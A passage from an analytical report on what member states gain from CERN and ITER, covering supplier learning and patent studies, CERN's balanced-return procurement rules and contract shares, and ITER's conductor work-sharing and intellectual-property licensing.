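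Russia lost the chance to train the next group. A doctoral student at a Moscow institute can still read CERN's published results but can't spend two years building a detector there, and the skills of older colleagues will gradually go out of date. The new rules may also push people to leave, because they apply to institutes rather than nationality, and a Russian physicist can keep working at CERN by taking a job in another country. The number who have done so is not publicly known.

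Russia is a favourable case for keeping expertise without CERN, because it has its own accelerators and a long tradition of building them. If Portugal lost access to CERN, it would still have LIP and the people it had trained, but many of them would probably leave because the country has no large facility for them to work on.

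## What firms learn from CERN contracts

People who train at CERN can take their skills to another country, but a supplier's staff and workshop usually stay where they are. Supply contracts could therefore be a more dependable way to build capacity at home. Economists have studied CERN's suppliers since the 1970s, and most conclude that the suppliers benefit. Firms seem to learn a good deal when they have to develop something for CERN, but little when they sell it a standard product. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because none of the main studies compares suppliers with firms that bid for the same contract and lost.

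### The first estimates

In 1975 and 1984, CERN studied its suppliers' "economic utility", the extra revenue and cost savings that firms attributed to their CERN contracts. The 1984 team interviewed 160 of the 519 firms that had supplied high-technology components. It found about three francs of utility for every franc CERN had spent with them, according to Castelnovo, Florio and colleagues in *The economic impact of technological procurement for large-scale research infrastructures* (2018).

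A ratio of three to one overstates what a country gains. Extra sales are not profit, since a firm that sells more equipment also buys more steel and pays more wages. Some of the sales may come at the expense of another firm in the same country. The managers also had to guess what they would have sold without CERN. The team interviewed only high-technology suppliers, so it would be wrong to apply the ratio to everything CERN buys.

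Economic utility also counts a new customer in the same way as a new technique, although only the technique adds to a country's capacity.

### How a contract teaches a firm

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that firms learn by trying to solve problems, and that repeating the same task teaches them less each time. CERN's hardest orders give firms new problems to solve because no existing product meets the specification. Some of the LHC's main magnets, for example, work at −271.3°C, which is colder than outer space, so a firm can't supply parts for them from its existing catalogue.

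CERN's engineers specify what a part must do and work out with the supplier how to make it. The supplier builds and tests prototypes, and changes the design or the process when they fail. By the time it delivers the part, its staff know which approaches work and which do not, and they can use that knowledge for other customers. *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2019) describes a supplier of insulation and protection equipment that developed or adapted products for CERN and then sold them in other markets. An Italian firm that had made cryostats, the insulated vessels that keep magnets cold, went on to work for ITER.

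In interviews with 28 CERN suppliers, three-quarters reported that the contracts had a high effect on their technical know-how and 64 percent on their reputation, but the effect on sales and new customers was weaker. One multinational said it had learned to design products with its customers and to visit the places where they use them. Commercial customers often prevent this because they want to keep their work confidential.

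Some of the benefit comes through people who leave CERN. A former senior engineer at CERN co-founded a Spanish firm that made parts for the LHC's magnets. An Austrian company that supplied control software found that CERN scientists recommended it after returning to their national institutes. It then won orders from cancer-therapy centres in Austria and Italy, and from ITER. Researchers who go home can therefore help a supplier in another member state as well as their own laboratory.

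A firm learns very little from supplying CERN with standard equipment, such as ordinary pumps from its warehouse. It earns its usual margin and may gain a reference that helps it attract other customers. In a survey by CERN (2025), 63 percent of the suppliers that replied said they used CERN as a marketing reference. Castelnovo and colleagues compare this with shops advertising that they supply the British royal family.

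Many orders fall between these extremes. The Turkish company 2M Kablo has supplied CERN with low-voltage cables since 2019. These cables are not frontier technology, but Rosemberg and colleagues report that the company credits CERN with improving its technical expertise, quality standards and credibility abroad.

Learning can also be expensive. One maker of superconducting cable has supplied three generations of CERN accelerators, but the orders were not very profitable, and it had to cut staff after delivering them. An Italian company lost money because it had to invest in a product before receiving precise technical requirements. A Swiss vacuum company that has worked with CERN since the 1960s now thinks carefully before it bids. Firms that have to lay off the people who did the development work also lose some of what they learned.

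### What suppliers report

Surveys suggest that suppliers learn more when they work closely with CERN. In 2003 Autio and colleagues published a survey of 154 suppliers that accounted for about half of CERN's purchases from 1997 to 2001. Of these, 44 percent reported technological learning and 38 percent had designed new products. Almost all valued CERN as a reference, but learning and new products were concentrated among firms that dealt with CERN often and had built good relations with its staff.

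Florio, Giunta and colleagues (2018), in *Big science, learning and innovation*, analysed survey answers from 669 CERN suppliers. They estimated how each factor changed the chance of a higher answer on a ranked scale, and mapped how the answers depended on one another. Suppliers with collaborative relations with CERN performed better, and more of the benefit reached others along the supply chain. The researchers conclude that governments should use public purchasing to encourage cooperation as well as competition.

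This result is plausible, but a questionnaire can't establish whether the close relationship with CERN or the gains came first. CERN's engineers may spend more time with suppliers that are already good. The same person may also have described both the relationship and the gains, and someone who enjoyed working with CERN would probably rate both highly.

CERN's own survey, which it ran in November 2024, is less useful as a measure of change because it covered firms that CERN had paid more than 50,000 francs in 2022 and 2023, whereas the earlier survey by Florio and colleagues covered firms that had helped to build the LHC. The share of suppliers that had found or opened new markets was 18 percent in the earlier survey and 52 percent in CERN's, and the share that had improved their technical knowledge was 55 percent in the earlier survey and 70 percent in CERN's. CERN sees a clear improvement,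 but the differences may simply reflect which firms received the questionnaire.

In the 2024 survey, 47 percent of respondents had developed new products while working with CERN, compared with 75 percent of those supplying vacuum and low-temperature equipment, particle detectors and optics. In these fields, CERN often needs something that nobody sells. Rosemberg and colleagues reanalysed the same answers and found that repeat contracts led to further innovation, but less so after the first few. This fits Arrow's argument that people learn less and less from repeating the same task.

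### Suppliers' accounts before and after the first order

Castelnovo and colleagues used company accounts instead of managers' opinions. CERN gave them its LHC construction records, which listed 1,296 suppliers with at least one order above 10,000 francs between 1995 and 2008. They found usable accounts for 365 of these firms, covering 1991 to 2014, and compared each firm's results before and after its first order.

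To separate CERN's effect from general economic growth, the study compared suppliers with firms that had not yet become suppliers. For example, if one firm got its first LHC order in 1998 and another in 2005, the second firm's performance until 2004 shows how a company good enough to win such an order develops without one. This is fairer than a comparison with an average firm, but it is still misleading if firms tend to win their first order just as they are improving. By 2008 every firm in the sample had become a supplier, so none were left to show what would have happened in the years to 2014 without CERN.

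With help from CERN experts, the researchers then classified orders on a five-point scale, from simple off-the-shelf goods (class 1) to frontier products that the firm and CERN staff design together (class 5). They counted firms whose first order fell into classes 3 to 5 as high-tech, and these made up 63 percent of the sample. The table gives the extra change per year after a firm's first order.

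| Measure | High-tech suppliers | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +37.0 million euros | +16.5 million euros |
| Operating profit | +8.6 million euros | −2.0 million euros (not significant) |
| Profit margin | +0.55 percentage points | +1.34 percentage points (not significant) |

The clearest difference is in operating profit, which rose only among high-tech suppliers. Intangible assets, which include some research and development spending, also rose only in that group. Revenue rose in both groups, as did patents when the researchers tested that link on its own. They also estimated the whole chain together, from the order to research, patents, productivity and profit. It held for high-tech suppliers, but for the others CERN orders had no positive effect on research or patents. Castelnovo and colleagues attribute the other suppliers' gains to reputation and access to new markets.

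The amounts in the table are far too large for a typical supplier. The median firm in the sample had annual revenue of 10.9 million euros and could hardly have added 37 million every year. Average revenue was 273 million, so a few very large companies must account for much of the estimated gain. The study is more reliable for showing that high-tech orders differ from others than for estimating how much a supplier should expect to earn.

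The sample is also unrepresentative. Swiss firms made up 30 percent of the original suppliers, but Swiss law does not require them to publish accounts, so the sample contains none. More than half of the remaining firms were French. The high-tech group includes class 3 orders, which are mostly off-the-shelf, but the researchers report similar results with a stricter definition.

On average, a supplier received LHC orders in only 2.2 different years. Growth that continued much longer could not have come from CERN's payments alone, which supports the idea that the contracts had a lasting effect.

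### From first order to first patent

Learning takes years to show up in patents. In 2019 Bastianin and colleagues estimated that suppliers began to file more patents five to eight years after their first CERN order. Bastianin, Castelnovo and Zirulia (2025), in *Overcoming the innovation threshold through innovative public procurement*, put the lag at three to seven years. They studied 741 LHC suppliers that had not filed a patent before 1995. Of these, 158 filed their first patent after they started working for CERN.

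Three years after its first CERN order, a firm without a patent was an estimated 5 to 6 percent more likely to file its first one that year. After six years it was about 9 percent more likely, and by the eighth year the effect had disappeared. The estimates showed no statistically significant effect in the two years before the order, which suggests that the firms had not already begun to patent more.

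It is less clear from the estimates when the effect starts. They rise smoothly from 2 percent two years before the order to 3 percent in the year of the order, 5 percent two years later and 9 percent in the sixth year. The main change in the third year is that the estimate becomes precise enough to be statistically significant, so the three-year lag depends partly on the size of the sample. The smooth rise could also mean that some firms were already improving when they won their first order.

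A lag of several years is still plausible, because a CERN supplier has to finish the contract, find another use for what it has learned and then do its own research for that use. In ordinary business, patent applications follow research spending by about a year, according to studies Bastianin and colleagues cite. The gap between academic research and new products is longer, at six to 20 years.

The delay matters to governments that have just joined CERN. If a Chilean firm wins its first CERN order in 2027, any effect on its patents would probably appear between 2030 and 2035, so an evaluation after three years would be too early to find it.

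Bastianin and colleagues found the effect mainly among small and medium-sized firms and high-tech suppliers. It also appeared among firms with below-median orders. This suggests that a firm can learn more from a small but difficult order than from a large, routine one, and that CERN's money did not simply pay for research the firms already wanted to do.

### Suppliers and similar firms

Two studies match CERN suppliers with similar firms that never worked for CERN. A weakness of both is that company records leave out qualities such as the skill of a firm's engineers.

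Bastianin and colleagues matched 640 LHC suppliers with 2,968 firms in the United States and Japan by industry, size, age and the number of patents per person in their region. They chose those countries because neither is a CERN member and CERN gives its contracts to firms in member states. The American and Japanese firms therefore missed out because of their location, not because CERN had judged them to be worse.

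Their results imply that becoming a supplier raised the yearly chance of a first patent by 59 percent, or by 86 percent when they used more matched firms. The lower estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 150 percent, so the true effect could be very small. Even a 59 percent increase can mean few additional firms with patents. If 1 percent of similar firms file a first patent each year, about 10 in 100 will have done so after ten years, compared with about 15 in 100 at the higher rate.

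The choice of countries only partly solves the selection problem. It explains why the American and Japanese firms were not suppliers, but the European firms still had to win their contracts. This could matter, because in the researchers' model suppliers were four to seven times as likely as the matched firms to start patenting, apart from any effect of the order. The method subtracts this gap, assuming it would have stayed the same without CERN. That is a strong assumption for such different groups, on separate continents and with separate patent systems.

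Rosemberg and colleagues matched newer suppliers with firms in the same country, which avoids the problem of different patent systems. Besides the 14 percent gain in turnover, they found 13 percent more jobs, 27 percent more tangible assets such as buildings and machines, and a 15 percent larger stock of patents. Intangible assets were 63 percent higher and rose within a year of the first order, while patents rose after about four years.

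One would expect this sequence if firms first invest in knowledge and then use it. But a rise within a year could also mean that firms were already expanding when they won the order. The 63 percent figure may be less dramatic than it sounds, because many suppliers have few intangible assets. The median in Castelnovo and colleagues' sample was 22,000 euros, and 63 percent of that is about 14,000.

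If a supplier's turnover rises by 14 percent and its employment by 13 percent, its sales per employee rise by less than 1 percent. This looks more like growth than higher productivity, so it is unclear how much the firm has learned. Castelnovo and colleagues did find higher sales per employee, but the effect was no longer significant when they looked at high-tech and other suppliers separately.

The longer-term results also depend on fewer firms than the headline suggests. There is no four- or five-year data for a firm that received its first order in 2023, so the patent effect has to come mainly from firms that received their first orders between 2016 and 2020.

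### How far to trust the results

None of these methods fully corrects for selection. Castelnovo and colleagues compare each firm with its own past, which removes permanent differences between firms, such as a long tradition of good engineering, but not changes that happen just before the order. Selection may also explain part of the success of Advafab, a Finnish maker of radiation sensors that Rosemberg and colleagues cite. It has supplied CERN since 2016, and its revenue grew by 270 percent in a decade.

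Patent studies may miss much of what suppliers learn, because many firms keep new processes secret or gain skills that cannot be patented. Of the 1,060 LHC suppliers that Castelnovo and colleagues could trace, 69 percent filed no patent during the period they studied. Patent studies could also overstate CERN's effect if a firm made an invention before its CERN contract and applied for the patent afterward.

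Bastianin and colleagues consider this second problem unlikely, partly because CERN owns any intellectual property from its procurement contracts. They argue that a firm would take a risk by showing CERN an unprotected invention. But Castelnovo and colleagues write that CERN leaves suppliers free to patent what they develop, even though Castelnovo worked on both papers. If CERN owns the results of a contract, a supplier can patent only what it develops afterwards, which would help to explain the long lag. If suppliers can patent the results themselves, there should be more patents in the first two years.

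Bastianin and colleagues also compared the titles of 19,200 patents with the categories of equipment CERN had bought, to show that the patents were related to the orders. They found a large overlap, but this is weak evidence of learning, because a refrigeration company will file patents on refrigeration whether or not it has worked for CERN.

Some researchers are more sceptical about CERN contracts in general. In a 2015 study of 14 Swedish firms, Åberg and Bengtson found that innovation happened mostly when CERN invited a firm to help develop a product that was not available off the shelf. This agrees with the results for high-tech orders, but also means that procurement alone does not make firms innovate.

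CERN's purchasing rules may limit what firms learn. It has awarded many contracts to the cheapest bidder that meets the specification, which favours firms that already know how to make the product over those that would have to pay for development. One supplier in CERN's 2024 survey asked for more emphasis on quality than on cost. CERN lists the option of awarding supply contracts on best value for money among its recent improvements.

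As with the wage studies, the researchers are not fully independent of CERN. All the studies of firms' accounts and patents use procurement records that CERN supplied, and one of Castelnovo's four co-authors worked at CERN. Bastianin, Castelnovo and Zirulia wrote their 2025 paper while contributing to CERN's study of the Future Circular Collider, the proposed successor to the LHC. The consultancy CSIL worked on both the 2018 paper and the 2026 report. CERN announced the 2026 results without margins of error. The researchers have published some results that are awkward for CERN, such as the weak effect of standard orders, but similar findings from a team with no connection to CERN would be reassuring.

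Such a team could compare suppliers with firms that narrowly lost if CERN gave it its records of unsuccessful bids. When the cheapest suitable bid wins, a firm that loses by 1 percent on price is probably very similar to the winner.

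## Which member states receive CERN's contracts

Firms in some member states win far more CERN contracts than firms in others, and so have more chances to learn from them. From 1999 to 2024, Switzerland's share of CERN's orders was about seven times its share of budget contributions, while Norway's was about a sixth. CERN gives some preference to firms from countries that receive few orders relative to their contributions, but for most of that period this seems to have mattered much less than being close to Geneva.

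### Juste retour

Bastianin and Del Bo (2019), in *Procurement in Big Science Centres*, trace juste retour to 1984, when Margaret Thatcher negotiated a cut in Britain's payments to the European budget because its small farming sector received little in subsidies. International laboratories apply the principle with varying strictness. The European Space Agency, whose objectives include building a European space industry, aims to return 100 percent of each member's contribution in contracts. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory tries to spread its orders fairly but is not strictly obliged to.

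CERN's contracts have to meet the technical requirements at the lowest possible cost, but CERN also aims for balanced returns to its member states. These aims can conflict, since the cheapest bid may come from a country that already receives more than its share. Critics of balanced returns have made this objection for decades.

### Who may bid and how CERN calculates return

CERN normally invites bids only for goods from member and associate member states. Goods count as coming from the country where the supplier makes them or carries out their last major transformation, so parts that a German company makes at its factory in Poland count as Polish. For services, CERN goes by where the bidder is established. According to CERN (2024), when the experiments buy with their own money, they can also approach firms in a non-member country that is helping to pay.

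CERN's purchasing procedure depends on the size of the order. Under thresholds that CERN raised in June 2024, staff need three bids for orders of at least 10,000 francs, and a market survey followed by a formal invitation to tender for orders of at least 400,000. The Finance Committee, on which the member states sit, must approve contracts of 1.5 million francs or more. A full tender takes about nine months and the simpler price enquiry about three.

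CERN calculates a country's return coefficient by dividing its share of purchases over the past four calendar years by its share of budget contributions over the same period. A country that paid 2 percent of the budget and received 1 percent of the purchases has a coefficient of 0.5. According to CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025*, the calculation for supplies leaves out utilities such as electricity, purchases made with outside funds, goods from non-members and orders below 2,000 francs. Long-term services on the site have a separate coefficient. A country counts as well balanced at 1.0 for supplies but at only 0.4 for services, because much of the service work is local.

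For the year from March 2026, CERN lists only seven of its 25 full members as well balanced for supplies: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland. CERN did meet its less demanding target of having no more than three countries with a return coefficient below 0.4 by the end of 2025, when only Norway and Israel were below that level.

### What preference under-served countries get

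The main preference is the alignment rule, which CERN's *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (2025) sets out for contracts above 100,000 francs. Suppose a French firm bids 1 million francs, a Polish firm 1.15 million and a Danish firm 1.18 million. France is well balanced, while Poland and Denmark are not, and both their bids are within 20 percent of the lowest. CERN therefore offers the Polish firm the contract if it will match the French price. If it refuses, the Danish firm gets the same offer, and the French firm wins only if both decline.

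A bid that combines goods from several countries qualifies for this treatment if poorly balanced countries supply at least 60 percent of its value. CERN can also split a contract among several firms whose bids are close to the lowest price, in which case the lowest bidder may get nothing if it is from a well-balanced country.

Alignment costs CERN nothing, because CERN still pays the lowest price. The Polish firm has to cut its price by 13 percent, so the rule favours firms that already know how to make the product, just as awarding contracts to the cheapest bidder does.

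Limited tendering goes further by excluding firms from better-served countries. Until 2024 CERN could use it only for countries with a coefficient below 0.4, and used it in eight of 133 price enquiries in 2023. In *Proposed changes to the Procurement Rules*, CERN's head of procurement, Lara, complained of a "yo-yo effect", in which a country lost this help as soon as its coefficient rose above 0.4. Having fewer eligible countries also reduced competition and possibly raised prices.

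CERN now opens limited tenders to the 12 countries with the lowest coefficients. According to CERN's *Guidelines for Limited Tendering*, the first group included Sweden, at 0.36, and the United Kingdom, at 0.50. CERN expects to restrict no more than a quarter of its tenders in this way, accounting for less than 15 percent of the total value. When it runs an open tender in parallel, it gives limited bids less preference on larger contracts, rejecting those that cost over 20 percent more than the open bid for contracts up to 500,000 francs and over 10 percent more for contracts above 1 million francs.

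### Technology, politics and distance

Bastianin and Del Bo tried to measure how much these rules mattered during the construction of the LHC. They studied 541 firms that registered for LHC contracts between 1997 and 2007, of which 285 received at least one order. With CERN's experts, they classed each firm as high-tech or low-tech. They then estimated its chance of receiving an order, controlling for its size, industry, year of registration and number of applications. The table gives their estimates in percent. The top two rows come from a version of the model that leaves out whether the firm is in a host state.

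| Location of the firm | Low-tech firm | High-tech firm |
|---|---|---|
| Well-balanced country | 53.2 | 63.1 |
| Poorly balanced country | 57.1 | 66.7 |
| Outside France and Switzerland | 37.3 | 49.0 |
| France or Switzerland | 74.2 | 82.3 |

Bastianin and Del Bo estimate that being in France or Switzerland raised a firm's chance of receiving a contract by 33 to 37 percentage points, about three times as much as being high-tech, which added 8 to 12 points. Being from a poorly balanced country added less than 4 points, and the effect was not statistically significant. They suggest that CERN finds nearby firms easier to monitor and communicate with. They conclude that technology matters most and political balance less, although their estimated effect of location is larger than that of technology.

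The technology result is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. High-tech firms made up 47 percent of the successful firms and 46 percent of the unsuccessful ones, and a clear difference appears only after the adjustments. When Bastianin and Del Bo removed the French and Swiss firms, the estimated effect was about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

The estimated political advantage is based on comparing countries with the same return coefficient, although poorly balanced countries have low coefficients by definition. Without that adjustment, firms from these countries did worse, making up 30 percent of the unsuccessful firms and 18 percent of the successful ones. CERN's preference may have helped them, but it did not make up for their disadvantages. These results predate the 2024 changes, and there seems to be no comparable estimate of the effects of wider limited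 tendering since then.

### Contract shares since 1999

The study by Streicher and Gabelberger, which CERN commissioned, is the longest record of where CERN's orders went. It includes the electricity, on-site services and outside funds that CERN leaves out of its own coefficients, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. The table shows average shares for 1999 to 2024, in percent. The last column adds the income each country received through suppliers further down the chain.

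| Country | Contributions | Contracts | Contracts ÷ contributions | Value added, whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 3.6 | 25.3 | 7.03 | 16.5 |
| France | 14.7 | 28.9 | 1.97 | 22.5 |
| Slovakia | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| Spain | 7.5 | 4.9 | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| Italy | 11.1 | 6.7 | 0.60 | 6.5 |
| United Kingdom | 15.4 | 6.2 | 0.40 | 6.2 |
| Germany | 20.5 | 7.0 | 0.34 | 9.3 |
| Poland | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.9 |
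| Sweden | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| Norway | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.8 |

The ratios for small countries are rough, because rounding matters more when the shares are small. Norway's could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.20.

France and Switzerland received 54 percent of the orders and paid 18 percent of the contributions. Even if every other order had gone to the remaining contributors, the ratio of their share of orders to their share of contributions would have averaged only 0.56. By this standard Italy and Spain did fairly well, while Germany did badly.

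Streicher and Gabelberger attribute the host states' lead to the need to buy many things locally, especially electricity, construction, repairs and security. By their breakdown, these categories account for about half of what French firms sold to CERN, which explains much of France's share. They explain less of Switzerland's share, because they account for about a quarter of Swiss sales, and Switzerland's share of orders would be no smaller if they were excluded. Construction is also less local than Streicher and Gabelberger suggest, since firms from other countries received almost half of it.

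The largest group of Swiss orders was for computers, electronics and optical equipment. The study assigns each order to the supplier's country, whereas CERN's coefficient uses the country where the goods were made. Some of these goods probably came from Swiss sales offices of foreign manufacturers, and if so, 7.03 overstates Switzerland's lead. Habit may also favour Swiss firms, since someone who needs a part quickly will tend to call a familiar firm nearby. In an undated presentation on smaller purchases, CERN tells its staff to contact firms in poorly balanced countries if possible and to avoid the host states.

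### Suppliers' suppliers

A Spanish firm that wins an order for power supplies may buy its circuit boards from China, so part of the money pays Chinese wages even though Spain gets the contract. Value added, a firm's sales minus its spending on materials and services, measures how much of an order each country keeps. CERN's orders averaged 573 million francs a year, and its contractors' own value added was 217 million, or 38 percent. Most of the rest went to their suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers.

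Streicher and Gabelberger traced these payments with an input-output model, which uses tables of how much each industry buys from every other industry, at home and abroad. Non-members received about 2 percent of the orders but about 13 percent of the value added, which includes the cost of replacing equipment that wears out during production. Among non-members, China benefited most. Its firms had almost no direct contracts, but its share of the value added rose from 0.5 percent to 5 percent over the period. The United States, which CERN counts as an observer rather than a non-member, received 3.1 percent of the contracts and 6.0 percent of the value added.

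The 13 percent may be slightly too high because the model's data do not cover Israel or Serbia separately. Both are members, but their value added seems to be counted in the "rest of world" group.

German industry also gains through the supply chain, because firms in other countries buy its components and machines. Germany's ratio rises from 0.34 on contracts to 0.45 on value added, and Norway's doubles to 0.35, but both countries still receive far less than they pay.

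These results show that CERN's money spreads well beyond its member states, but not that skills spread with it. Streicher and Gabelberger explicitly leave knowledge and technological spillovers out of their estimates. Their model also cannot distinguish difficult orders from easy ones, because it treats each supplier as an average firm in its industry and uses categories so broad that spacecraft and bicycles share one. A Chinese factory that sells standard circuit boards to a Spanish contractor adds value, but it may never learn that CERN was the final customer. It would probably earn similar sums from any large European buyer of electronics.

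Streicher and Gabelberger believe that their findings strengthen the case for widening CERN's membership. That is reasonable from CERN's side, because it could ask countries that earn from its budget to help pay for it. But the same findings give a government outside CERN a reason to stay out, since its firms already earn some of the money without a subscription. The stronger reason to join is direct contact with CERN's engineers, which the model does not measure.

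### Small and recent members

Small countries can reach balance with very few contracts. If CERN bought 200 million francs of eligible supplies in a year, Estonia would need orders of about 340,000 francs to match its share of the 2026 budget, while Germany would need about 41 million. One good supplier could be enough for Estonia, which became a full member only in 2024 and is already on the well-balanced list.

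A small country can also lose its position when a single contract ends, so its coefficient is a weak indicator of its industry's strength. The Czech Republic's ratio in the study was only 0.33, but the country is now well balanced under CERN's narrower measure. Slovenia, a full member since 2025, is still poorly balanced.

CERN also caps the return of associate members and treats a country that has reached its cap as well balanced. Croatia, Lithuania and Ukraine reached theirs in 2025, which means their firms have used up their countries' entitlements. Those entitlements are small because each country pays only about a million francs a year. Ukraine's coefficient for 2020 to 2023 had been just 0.27. Chile, a new associate, starts on the list for limited tenders, so its firms can compete for some contracts without French or Swiss rivals.

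### Low return and learning

A country's firms can still learn a good deal from CERN contracts when its return is low. Firms learn mainly from orders that require them to develop something, and the host states' lead is smaller in the fields where such orders are likely. France won orders worth about four times as much as Germany's overall, but only about one and a half times as much in electronics, electrical equipment and machinery. These three categories made up 57 percent of German sales to CERN and 21 percent of French sales. They include ordinary computers, so they are only a rough guide to learning.

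Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom also have strong engineering industries, so their low returns are probably not due to a lack of capable firms. Many of their firms probably have better-paying customers. A low return is worse for a country with a weak industry, because its firms may not win the orders they would learn the most from.

Raising the coefficient would not necessarily solve this problem, because it counts every franc equally. CERN sees consultancy as a good way to improve balance and cites five software development contracts in 2025 that involved firms from Greece, Portugal, Spain, Belgium and India. The work may be useful to these firms, but they do not learn to build accelerator parts by doing it. In radiofrequency equipment, where few firms in the member states can meet the specification, CERN has placed research and development orders to create more suppliers. A government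 that wants its industry to learn would do better to pursue orders like these than a coefficient of 1.0.

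## How ITER members make the parts themselves and share the know-how

Firms in some countries win hardly any of CERN's orders. ITER's members avoided this by agreeing in advance which of them would make which parts, so that each member's industry would have difficult components to build. Members also have rights to use what the others develop, though these rights are much weaker for a supplier's trade secrets than for research results. Dividing the work has made construction more complicated and probably slower and more expensive, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

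### One conductor from six members

ITER needs 18 toroidal-field coils, the magnets that stand around its ring-shaped vessel. They contain 88 kilometres of superconducting cable, which loses its electrical resistance when cold enough. According to ITER's *Completion of first tokamak hardware acknowledged*, the cable consists of 900 niobium-tin strands and 522 copper strands inside a steel jacket. Helium flows through it, and it carries 68,000 amperes.

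The members first divided the conductor among six of them: China, Europe, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe took about 20 kilometres and the United States about seven. The ITER council can move work between members, but only if those members agree, and their overall shares of the cost stay the same.

The ITER Organization signed eleven procurement arrangements with the domestic agencies for the conductors of ITER's magnets between 2007 and 2009, according to *ITER superconductor production nears completion* (2015). The arrangements specify how suppliers and manufacturing processes must qualify and at which steps inspectors check the work, and they require the agencies to test full-size samples.

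Each agency next placed contracts with industry. The American agency bought niobium-tin strand from two firms, Luvata Waterbury in Connecticut and Oxford Superconducting Technologies in New Jersey. Europe also used two suppliers, in case one failed. *European superconductors for ITER Magnets* (2021) describes how Europe bought copper strand from Luvata in Finland and hired ICAS, an Italian consortium, to make the cable and fit the jacket. Durham University regularly checked the strand suppliers' measurements.

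Before full production could start, a sample of the conductor had to pass a test at SULTAN in Switzerland, which ITER's *Long-term contract for conductor testing* describes as the only facility able to do this. Engineers put a four-metre sample in a strong magnetic field, ran 68,000 amperes through it and measured the temperature at which it began to lose its superconductivity. A higher temperature means a larger safety margin for the magnet. They also loaded the sample 700 to 1,000 times, because the conductor's niobium-tin is sensitive to strain and its performance could decline with use. Some samples failed, but each of the six agencies had at least one that passed, with measured temperatures of 6.0 to 6.9 degrees above absolute zero, according to *Results of the TF conductor performance qualification samples for the ITER project*.

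The agencies then made the long lengths of conductor for the coils. The American share was nine lengths of about 765 metres, plus a dummy length for winding practice and two 100-metre lengths for qualification, according to US ITER's *Toroidal Field Coil Conductor* (2026). The ITER Organization and the agencies monitored the factories, and outside laboratories repeated the most important tests.

World production of niobium-tin strand was at most 15 tonnes a year in 2007, according to the magazine Cold Facts. Dulon (2013) reported in *Toroidal field coils* that suppliers in six ITER members made more than 400 tonnes for ITER's toroidal field coils between 2009 and July 2013. That is roughly 90 tonnes a year.

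Factories in Europe and Japan wound the finished conductor into coils. The United States completed its deliveries in 2017, and ITER reported signed acceptance certificates for all nine lengths. A member that completes work like this receives the credit set in its procurement arrangement.

All six members made strand and cable, but not all of them learned to make the whole conductor. The ITER Organization qualified only four facilities to put the cable in its jacket, according to ITER's *The end of a nine-year journey*. ICAS jacketed the last American length in Italy, using steel tubes that the American agency had bought in Japan. China's first successful sample contained strand from Oxford Superconducting Technologies, according to ITER's *ASIPP successfully qualified first toroidal field conductor sample*. The common test is good evidence that every member could deliver working conductor,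 but weaker evidence of which members could make it alone.

### Who may use the results

The annex on information and intellectual property in the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) defines generated property as anything that a member, its domestic agency, a contractor or the ITER Organization creates, or acquires full ownership of, while carrying out the Agreement. Background property is anything they created or acquired before the Agreement took effect in October 2007, or outside its scope.

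Members and their contractors own the intellectual property they create, and each member's law determines which of them holds the rights. The other members get licences, on terms that depend on the type of property and how they want to use it.

| Type of property | Publicly funded fusion research | Commercial fusion power | Uses outside fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Owner must grant a free, irrevocable licence | Owner must offer a licence on terms at least as good as it gives others | Annex encourages commercial deals |
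| Background, not confidential | Owner must grant a free, irrevocable licence if ITER needs the property | Owner must make its best efforts to supply the part on reasonable terms or license the property | Annex encourages owner to make it available |
| Background, confidential | Owner must make its best efforts to license the property or supply the part, for payment | Owner must make its best efforts to supply the part on reasonable terms or license the property | Annex encourages owner to make it available |

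The licences are non-exclusive, so the owner can keep using the property and license it to others. The rules on background property cover only what a member builds into the parts it supplies. For research, they apply when the property is necessary to build, operate or repair ITER or to do research connected with it, or when the council decides before a procurement that it is necessary. A member may pass its licence for generated property to others on its own territory, for publicly funded research or for commercial fusion. For background property, it may pass the free research licence only to research institutes and universities.

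If a Japanese firm develops a new way to weld coil cases under its ITER contract, Korea's publicly funded fusion laboratories may use it free of charge. If Korea wants a Korean company to use it in a commercial power plant, the Japanese side has to offer a licence on terms at least as good as it gives anyone else. The annex sets no price, and if the firm has never licensed the method, there are no earlier terms to compare the offer with. If the firm had instead used a secret method from 2003, even the Korean laboratories would have to pay. The firm would have to make its best efforts to reach a deal but would not be required to reach one.

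The ITER Organization owns what its own staff create and must license it to the members, free for fusion research and on equal terms for commercial use. It also gets a free licence to the confidential supplier information it needs to build, run and repair the reactor, but it can use that information only for those purposes and must keep it confidential. Licences remain valid if a member leaves. The council must agree unanimously on the rules for licensing generated intellectual property to firms from outside the membership.

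Two other provisions limit what members can learn from each other. The Agreement does not require members to transfer equipment or technology against their own export-control laws. The annex treats know-how as intellectual property only if someone has documented it, in writing or otherwise, which excludes most tacit knowledge of the kind researchers bring home from CERN.

### What a member sees of other members' parts

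All the members started with a complete engineering design of the reactor, produced by an earlier ITER collaboration. A shared database also lets them see what the others create. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) explains that agencies and contractors use the database to declare their background and generated property, and that it also holds publications and licences. Declared property can then be licensed, so the database seems to be more a catalogue than a library of factory drawings. The annex does entitle members to copy and distribute, for non-commercial purposes, drawings, reports and other information that comes directly from the project, unless it is protected intellectual property.

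Members can learn more about the conductor than about many other parts. The agencies registered their strand in a common conductor database, although it is unclear how much of the others' data each could read. Researchers also published the results of the SULTAN tests. Korean engineers can therefore find out how well American conductor performed, but not how Oxford Superconducting Technologies made the strand. Europe and Japan learned more from the other members' conductor because their factories had to wind it.

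A firm that expects to license its improvements to foreign competitors has less reason to put its best ideas into an ITER part. The model contract of Fusion for Energy, the European agency, requires contractors to license their background intellectual property to the ITER Organization or other members on request, under the terms of the annex. Many contractors find the rules restrictive, according to CSIL's *Fusion for Energy Impact on Europe's Economy and Industrial Competitiveness* (2026), which the agency commissioned. The European Space Agency, by contrast, lets its contractors keep what they develop and takes only a right to use it.

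### Why members duplicated the work, and what it cost

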